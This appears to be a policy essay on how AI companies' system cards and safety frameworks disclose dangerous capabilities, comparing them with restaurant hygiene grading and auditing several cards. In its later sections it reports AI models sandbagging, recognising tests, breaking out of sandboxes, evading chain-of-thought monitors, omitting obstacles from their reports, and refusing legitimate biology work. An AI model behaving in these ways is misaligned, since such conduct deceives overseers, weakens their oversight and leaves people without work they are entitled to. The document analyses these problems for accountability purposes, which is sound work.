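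In the laboratory experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not disclose it, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may behave differently from students estimating coins, so it would be rash to conclude that candid system cards make companies less careful. But the experiments do suggest that disclosing an interest in a result is a poor substitute for removing that interest.

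### Which conditions carry over to AI

Disclosure worked best when the measure was simple, the audience could choose an alternative, outcomes were frequent enough to learn from, and someone outside the business did the inspecting. The water reports suggest that not all of these conditions are essential, but system cards and briefings meet them poorly.

Los Angeles inspectors started at 100 and deducted fixed amounts: five points for food at an unsafe temperature, three for cockroaches, two for a working but dirty toilet. Diners didn't need to know the scoring rules, because the letter grade was in the window when they were deciding where to eat. Presentation matters a good deal even when the information is the same. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to put hygiene scores online. According to a 2018 conference version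 of the paper, posting the scores cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. Adding a prominent warning for these restaurants cut intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to earn another.

The closest thing to a letter grade in a system card is a rating such as "low" risk. But AI companies have no common list of deductions, so one company's "low" may not mean the same as another's. A letter grade for AI models would probably be misleading if introduced now, because nobody knows how many points to deduct for an ability to help with a cyberattack. Companies would also aim at whatever the grade measured. Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that graded health insurers might chase the best grade even if the criteria were not the right ones for them. Officials at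 a briefing can ask questions instead of relying on a letter grade, but they still need some common scale to compare companies.

*Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that repeat custom gives restaurants some reason to stay clean, and that posted grades improved hygiene further. Diners who dislike a grade can protect themselves by eating elsewhere. Businesses that have built their software around one company's AI model will find it harder to switch, and they are mostly not the people at risk. For officials, the equivalent of eating elsewhere would be the power to delay a release or demand a change.

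Rare harm is probably the hardest problem. Ho and colleagues turned to the Los Angeles study because they were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and wanted to use hospital admissions as the main outcome. They found that admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent reduction would be hard to detect in the trial. Los Angeles County had only about 213 salmonella admissions a year in the late 1990s, and a few outbreaks can dominate a count that small. Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper that designs good enough to avoid false alarms could miss large effects.

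Researchers can't judge system cards by counting AI catastrophes before and after their introduction, because an absence of catastrophes could mean either that the cards helped or that none would have happened anyway. They would have to measure something more frequent, such as how quickly companies repair weak safeguards. They could also give procurement staff or officials different versions of a card and see whether the version changes their decisions. Such a trial would be cheap, but nobody seems to have run one.

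AI disclosure compares least favorably with restaurant grading on outside inspection. Los Angeles inspectors visited restaurants unannounced two or three times a year, making about 75,000 inspections in 2003. Yet Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable. The inspectors who apparently turned an 89 into a 90 had no financial stake in the restaurant, whereas an AI company has a very large one when it judges whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, and the close cases matter most. Government testers are more like hygiene inspectors, but they work by agreement with the company, so they can hardly arrive unannounced.

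Most of this evidence also comes from compulsory disclosure, and even the voluntary cases involved legal requirements. Restaurants in Maricopa County could keep a grade offline, but they could not refuse inspection. Los Angeles could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, whether or not diners had read its grade card. Massachusetts water suppliers had to meet legal standards as well as report on them. These studies therefore measure what publicity adds to an existing system of inspection and penalties. They do not show publicity working without such a system, which is the situation of a company that tests its own model and voluntarily publishes a system card.

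## How a system card reaches its conclusion

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic placed the model past CB-1, its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, but short of CB-2, its threshold for new ones. Anthropic set both thresholds itself, so a reader has to work out how much of the argument holds up without trusting the company. It helps to separate the results Anthropic shows from those it only asserts. A result is shown if the company publishes enough, such as a score and the method behind it, for a competent outsider to catch a mistake, and asserted if outsiders have only the company's word.

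### The threat and the two thresholds

The threat is that a model will supply knowledge an attacker lacks. In the card for Mythos 5.1, a closely related model released three weeks earlier, Anthropic explained that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model would functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

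Anyone can examine this step because it is an argument rather than a measurement. One could object that a group might already have experts and only need to work faster. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict posted on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR described the assessment as covering both replacing expert researchers and meaningfully accelerating them. Anthropic's own summaries emphasize replacement.

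In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So a model can give serious help to a capable group and still count as below CB-2, and a finding of "not CB-2" doesn't mean the model is of little use for novel weapons.

The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to it in the contents. The June and September verdicts may therefore be based on somewhat different criteria, even though the label is the same.

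The dispute over Opus 5.5 is about the CB-2 verdict. The CB-1 verdict needs little checking because Anthropic treats the model as having that capability and accepts the burden of the safeguards.

### The tests and the people who took them

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across all its biology and chemistry tests. To understand what that means, a reader has to open the Mythos 5.1 card, which devotes 16 of its about 210 pages to these tests.

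Some of the tests are automated. In those for CB-2, the model solves computational problems that involve designing biological sequences or predicting their properties. MCNAIR noted that, as far as it knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May, so Anthropic was judging its September model with tests at least three months old. Reusing tests can be useful because it allows comparison between models, but a test loses its value once every new model does well on it.

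Other tests involve people. In one, teams used a model to work through a scientific scenario and wrote a report, which graders scored. Anthropic gave some of the Opus 5.5 results in its later card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days. No report produced with any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is roughly whether the plan would work.

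Even with these figures, an outsider would struggle to repeat the exercise. They would need similar experts, the same scenarios and graders with the same standards. They would also need a version of the model without safeguards, because the public version blocks much of the relevant science. For example, when SecureBio, which tests AI models on biology, ran two of its test sets on the older models Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, they refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions, but outscored the newer model SecureBio was assessing on the questions they did answer.

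Publishing the full set of questions could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers in training. But an independent biologist would most want to see the scenarios and the grading scheme.

Outside testers could partly make up for this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two that examined the model before release: Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's work concerned automated AI research. It had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement and used five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it, and METR stressed that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its determination, but that sentence is in the paragraph on AI research and does not support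 the verdict on weapons.

### Weaknesses that decide the verdict

Anthropic bases its case against CB-2 on the model's weaknesses. It writes that Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit how far the model can stand in for scarce experts. The word "several" leaves open the possibility that Opus 5.5 improved on the others.

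The neighbouring cards give examples of such weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic attributed that model's lower biological risk partly to its habits of checking its own work unproductively and over-engineering answers because it misjudged the size of the task. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

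These faults are believable to anyone who has used a language model for research, but it is less clear how much protection they offer. A skilled user can discard an irrelevant paper, and better instructions might stop a model from over-engineering. The teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and the tools rather than to the model's ability. A group with a better set-up might therefore get more out of the same model, in which case the scores would understate the danger.

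The argument from weaknesses is also the hardest part to publish, because explaining in detail why a weapon plan would fail comes close to explaining how to fix it. Anthropic responsibly describes the faults in general terms, but this means readers can't judge whether they are as serious as the company believes. Readers probably have to trust Anthropic more on this point than on any other.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would undermine the argument altogether, because a model that hides its ability looks less capable than it is. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. That is some reassurance, but the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

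### A verdict by comparison

Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 on the model's resemblance to Mythos 5.1, which had also fallen short. It used the same reasoning in July, when it found that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. These comparisons save work and are sensible if the conclusion about the earlier model was well supported.

In June, Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". On 1 September it held the verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, the summary for Opus 5.5 stated the verdict without any such qualification. The comparison could not have made the company more certain, because a model that closely resembles a doubtful case is also doubtful. Someone who read only the Opus 5.5 summary would not learn about this uncertainty.

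Comparisons also let small changes accumulate. If each model is 10 percent more capable than the one before, then after five such increases the newest model is 61 percent more capable than the first, even though no single increase seems to justify changing the verdict.

In seven weeks, the graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model rose by almost 80 percent, from 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in a scenario about rare-earth metals. Both subjects are presumably safe stand-ins for work on weapons, and how well skill in them carries over to weapons work is a matter of judgement.

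Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. The best report, by a team of bacteriophage experts, scored no higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but misjudged which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz calls the results "a modest improvement all around" and agrees with the verdict. That seems right about feasibility but too relaxed about speed. If the participants used their full 16 hours, they did in two working days what graders thought would otherwise take fifteen. Both that estimate and the participants' own statements are guesses about what would have happened without the model, so they should carry somewhat less weight. The feasibility score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. It reflects the difficulty of the task or the shortness of the time if the same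 experts would score 3 without any model. If a world-class team would score 9, there is a real gap between that team and the participants.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

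### From the verdict to the safeguards

The verdict only loosely determines the safeguards. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 received the same verdict, past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as the older Opus 4.8 and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports the company's reason, which was that Opus 5.5's biology and cybersecurity abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5.1.

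To its credit, Anthropic seems to have added protection despite doubting its own verdict, which would limit the harm if the verdict is wrong. The verdict would then matter more for the vetted organisations to which Anthropic gives more permissive access than for ordinary users, whose requests pass through the safeguards. Researchers whose work the safeguards obstruct can apply for this access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes.

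Safeguards are also the part of the argument that outsiders can most easily test. The day after the release, a researcher and a molecular biologist spent $4.59 asking Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) about a method for preparing clinical samples. According to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and all the others answered. The biologist scored the answers from two of the open-weight models at 85 percent and the answer from Opus 5 at 75 percent.

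One question is a tiny sample, but it is enough to confirm that the safeguards exist and can block legitimate work, though not whether they would stop someone trying to build a weapon. Testing that properly requires people who know what dangerous help looks like and have permission to seek it, so here the public again depends largely on Anthropic and the testers it invites.

The phrase "the same safeguards" is inexact, because the safeguards on Fable 5 had changed over the summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. In November, Fable 5.2 reduced biology blocks again, by about 40 percent compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones. They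 may be, but blocks would fall whether the filter had become more accurate or merely more lenient.

### Would any result have changed the answer?

In its summary, Anthropic names no result that would have changed its conclusion about Opus 5.5. It doesn't say, for example, whether it would have declared CB-2 if one team using the model had produced a report that scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or whether it would have taken two such reports or a score of 7. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Mythos 5.2, asking for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by feel, and that this usually leads to good decisions, but he is not convinced that this approach would give advance warning of a sudden change.

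A company can reasonably defend relying on judgement rather than a fixed threshold. Nobody can ethically make a novel weapon to test whether a model helps, so every test is a proxy. Each exercise has only a few teams, so one talented group or one generous grader could push a score over the threshold. A company bound by such a threshold might have to declare a danger it didn't believe in or, worse, ignore one that its tests had missed.

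A threshold set in advance doesn't determine the conclusion either. For a different risk, harmful manipulation, one of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign, and a certain range of scores corresponds to the risk threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within that range. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models had begun to reach the top of the scale and because the targets were simulated people. These are fair criticisms of the test, but they would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made them before seeing the score.

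Still, that example is better for the reader than the biology verdict. Because Anthropic had linked a range of scores to the threshold, it had to explain in public why a score in that range did not count, and others can dispute the explanation. It could do something similar for CB-2 without binding itself, for instance by saying that it would presume the threshold had been crossed after a feasibility score of 6 from two teams, unless it could give reasons to the contrary.

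OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts come closer to this. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated its models High, the level below Critical, because they could find vulnerabilities and parts of an attack but had been unable to carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets by themselves. Readers therefore knew what to look for next. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It changed its verdict after the model found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and combined them to get from an ordinary account to full control, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

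The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because cyberattacks are far easier to test. A model can break into a practice system without hurting anyone. OpenAI's threshold for Critical also leaves room for judgement. A model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks of every severity in "many" hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how new a strategy must be.

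### What OpenAI declared about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI declared in a system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, that both models had reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. It also declared that Astra, but not Sol, had reached High for AI self-improvement, making Astra the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public.

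A model declared to have reached High or Critical can still be released. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. When GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, OpenAI slowed development and strengthened its protections. It had also paused one kind of training on models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems. But it was also dealing with the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the pause can't be attributed to the threshold alone. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI restricted the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small group that it approves separately.

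A High rating for self-improvement calls for a different kind of protection because the danger begins inside the company. OpenAI says a model helping with research could corrupt the results that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test code or giving misleading accounts of experiments. It could also obtain credentials or run without permission. OpenAI responded by monitoring its models more closely and tightening containment during internal training and testing. Outsiders can test whether a model refuses a request, but they can see very little of these internal measures.

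OpenAI based its self-improvement verdict on five tests. In one, the model has to work out why real OpenAI experiments failed. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this test because it uses the company's own code and logs. In another, the model has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model, a task close to a public competition that METR also adapted for testing Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thought the tests were too limited to give a full picture but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model, which outsiders cannot verify either.

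| | Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1, not CB-2 | CB-1, not CB-2 | High, not Critical |
| Main biology evidence | Close to Mythos 5.1; work graders valued at 8.4 working days | 15 working days; feasibility still at most 3 out of 10 | Slightly worse on High-level tests, slightly better on Critical-level ones |
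| Cybersecurity | No sign of novel offensive capabilities | Below Anthropic's Tier 2 | Critical |
| Automated AI research | Below threshold | Below threshold | High for Astra only |
| Biology or cyber access | Expanded biology safeguards | More permissive access for vetted users | Fewer cyber refusals for a small approved group |

In the cybersecurity row, Anthropic's Tier 2 means a model can run cyber operations autonomously from start to finish, using newly developed methods of attack, adapting and persisting. That sounds a lot like OpenAI's Critical. One company says its model has crossed its threshold and the other says its model hasn't, but without a common scale, the difference may come from the definitions rather than the models. Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so the label will stay the same even if its next model is much better at hacking.

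### Regressions in the open

OpenAI reported several ways GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 Astra. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards), and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Readers can compare these useful admissions with the earlier card, although the baseline has shifted a little. OpenAI (2026) noted in that card's change log on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

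The biology results were more puzzling. In its own tests, OpenAI found little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Two experts judged the new Astra weak overall at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. That is possible, but different tests of a broad skill often disagree, and the published results don't show which explanation is right. OpenAI says it is starting to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology, using four scenarios that it is still developing.

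OpenAI includes conflicting results from outsiders, which lets readers see how uncertain its conclusion about biology is. Anthropic's one-line comparison between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 gives readers much less information.

The most serious regression is in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But OpenAI is relying on closer monitoring to manage the risk of self-improvement, even though it reports in the same card that the model has become harder to monitor. It is unusual for a company to publish such plain evidence against its own safeguard, and OpenAI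 released the model despite that evidence.

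## How complete and punctual the cards have been

Reading one card does not show whether other companies publish as much, but several research groups have scored batches of cards and policies against fixed checklists. Most of these documents date from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models they describe, so the scores are better evidence about reporting habits than about current models.

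### Three cards against a checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests (tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks) of chemical and biological capability. It lists 28 things that a card should include about such tests, among them the threat the test concerns, the number of questions, how the graders worked, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, how well human experts did, and what the company concluded. A card gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Only information in the card itself counts, but a company can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them.

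In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write it, and they let the companies' safety teams object before settling the grades. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. The o3 card met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological threats. The best result on any test was 11 of 23 for the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 for the Gemini card.

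These were among the most detailed cards of their time. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or one with too little information to grade. Still, every card failed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's ability, or said what results would have changed the company's conclusion. More than a year later, the summary of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card still left out the last of these.

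Google's card shows how much one missing item can matter. Under STREAM, a card should compare the model's score with that of human experts, or explain why it can't and offer another basis for comparison. A card earns half a point for giving the experts' scores. To earn the full point, it must also give a margin of error and mention any important difference between the experts' test and the model's.

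Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors on each of six tests, but they couldn't tell whether that was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues took a few expert scores from earlier papers on the tests and added them to Google's chart. The results looked much more worrying with this comparison, because Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

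The comparison with experts makes the model look better than it should. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while the model had to choose only one. To earn full marks, the card would have had to disclose this difference. But comparing a model only with other models from the same developer is worse. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which small steps build up, and this weakens Anthropic's comparisons between its own models.

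The format of that virology test also affected OpenAI's card. OpenAI used the easier version and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. SecureBio recommended a method only after the card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have noted that it had departed from it. OpenAI did state which format it had used, so a specialist could have suspected that the test was too easy to show improvement, but most readers would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

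McCaslin and colleagues say a card can comply with STREAM even if its tests and risk judgements are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders can see the flaws. They warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. Its first version also leaves out exercises in which people work with the model, though these exercises supplied much of the evidence in Anthropic's later verdicts on biological weapons.

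### Which dangers the cards cover

STREAM can grade only tests that a company reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which tests eight companies reported in four areas of risk, covering one model from each company and giving no numerical scores. The fourth area, scheming and misalignment, concerns models that deceive people or pursue aims their developers did not intend.

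| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests; methods in a separate paper |
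| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentions tests, no methods | Tests, outline of methods | Nothing | Nothing |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Nothing | Tests and methods |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far larger than any gap STREAM found between OpenAI and Google. Z.ai said it had run its final safety tests on the version it released, but disclosed nothing in any of the four areas. Alibaba's lack of disclosure may extend to its smaller models. *EvalCards* includes a template that researchers filled in for the company's small Qwen3-4B-Base model, and it has no entries under safety evaluations.

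A full cell in the table can still conceal gaps in testing, and the table doesn't distinguish thorough testing from a few public tests. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 devotes 12 pages to biological tests, some developed with outside specialists, but the company ran no tests for chemical weapons. xAI covered biology and chemistry with four benchmarks on a single page and did not say whether the results crossed any threshold in its safety framework.

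A card's score also depends on which documents the scorer counts. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google had published the methods for its scheming tests in a separate research paper. Under STREAM's rules, the card would get no credit for such a paper. The stricter rule seems right for a busy official, who probably won't look for the paper, but it makes Google seem more secretive than it was.

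The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, awards developers up to 100 points for disclosures on subjects from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had also changed some of the indicators. IBM scored highest, with 95, but it does not make the models that worry security agencies, so it has less bad news to disclose. A high score on such a general index is therefore weak evidence of candour about dangerous capabilities.

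### The policies behind the cards

If a company's safety framework is vague, a reader has little to check the card against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company promises to identify, measure and reduce risks, and to decide who is in charge.

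Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

The scores are low partly because they hold the companies to the standards of airlines and nuclear plants, which have had decades to work out their procedures. It is more telling that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. This wording is too vague for a card to show that a company broke its commitment.

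Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on whether they describe a process, so a poor process can earn full marks. A company gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. They also took promises at face value, which favours companies that write good frameworks but do little to carry them out.

Such rankings depend heavily on their criteria and evidence. Meta's framework finished just ahead of Google DeepMind's because it makes firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that includes evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

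### Complete does not mean rigorous

The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers test results of every kind, most of them unrelated to danger. The project, which is separate from the similarly named EvalCards, assembled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. It checked whether anyone had published the basic settings needed to rerun the test for each combination of model, benchmark and measure. These settings are the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length. Tests in which a model carries out a task by itself need two more settings, on planning and limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations.

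In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic test settings, while the outsiders' contained about 17 percent of them. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the database did not capture, but anyone repeating a company's test from this record would usually have to guess how the company ran it.

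Another of their headline figures, that the median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation it should have, deserves less weight because 424 of the 635 benchmarks had no matching descriptive record in the database. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a record scored 93 percent for completeness and those without one scored 11 percent. The median therefore probably reflects missing records in the database more than poor documentation of the benchmarks.

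Reuel and colleagues warn that their own measure invites "safetywashing", in which a developer could present a high score for completeness as evidence of a good test. For this reason they give no letter grades or pass marks, though they concede that people may misread the scores anyway. The risk seems real, because filling in a temperature setting takes much less work than designing a harder test. Checklists are most useful to an outsider who intends to repeat the test or challenge it.

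### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House, and others joined later. They promised to publish a report on every significant new model within the commitments' scope. Each report was to cover the model's capabilities and limits, its effects on society and the company's safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities if they could be published responsibly.

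The scope of the commitments was narrow and ambiguous. They covered only models more powerful than the "current" frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 named as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments cover almost every large model released since, but if it meant the day of release, a company has to report only on a model more powerful than any already released. The text set no deadline for reports.

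The Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a firmer deadline, but for safety frameworks rather than system cards. Companies promised to publish a framework by the next international summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be transparent with the public about how they carried it out, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments did not require companies to publish a card on the day they released a model.

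Stelling and colleagues found that twelve signatories had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, has a blank row in the table even though it had promised to be open. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, so gaps in their rows don't mean they broke a promise.

Companies make further promises in their frameworks. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category it tracks and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". Anthropic said it "will publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models". Both are clearer than the Seoul text about what to publish, but neither passage includes a timetable.

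### Late cards and missing ones

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025. A short card followed in mid-April, and the fuller one that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. According to *Time*, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in August of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

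Google has a reasonable argument that it kept to the wording of its commitments, because neither set gave a date for publishing a card. But "experimental" describes the company's plans for a product, and the label does not make a model that the public can already use any less dangerous. A company that can delay a card by calling a model experimental can decide for itself when its duty to report begins.

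OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This is a reasonable reading of the 2023 promise if "current" means the day of release, since OpenAI had stronger models by then, but a poor one if the frontier is GPT-4, which GPT-4.1 was meant to improve on. OpenAI could have settled most of the worry by saying which stronger model's tests covered GPT-4.1.

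xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The card that the Future of Life Institute used carries the date 20 August in its file name, about six weeks after the release. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, so only its Seoul promise and its own framework applied. Of the three cases this is the plainest breach, because xAI presented Grok 4 as its most capable model and could not easily call it experimental or behind the frontier.

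We cannot infer from three well-known cases how often cards come late. That would require a list of every frontier release and the date of its card, including releases nobody complained about. The nearest thing to such a list is a 2025 study in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about all eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. But the scores cover subjects besides reporting, such as the security of model files, and a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it would lose marks.

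A company that must publish a card on release day may write it in a hurry. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety staff have sometimes had only hours or days to consider test results before a release, and one of their criteria is that a card should state how long staff had. It would be better to delay the release until the card is ready, though that is also the most expensive option for the company.

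### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can change a commitment it finds inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that the results caused the change, and a company may have good reasons to revise a draft. But someone who read only the final framework and the Grok 4 card would not know that the model had exceeded the draft's thresholds.

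They found other frameworks that had grown weaker between versions without a clear explanation. A log of changes, with reasons, would let outsiders tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. The lack of one is hard to excuse, since keeping it would take almost no effort.

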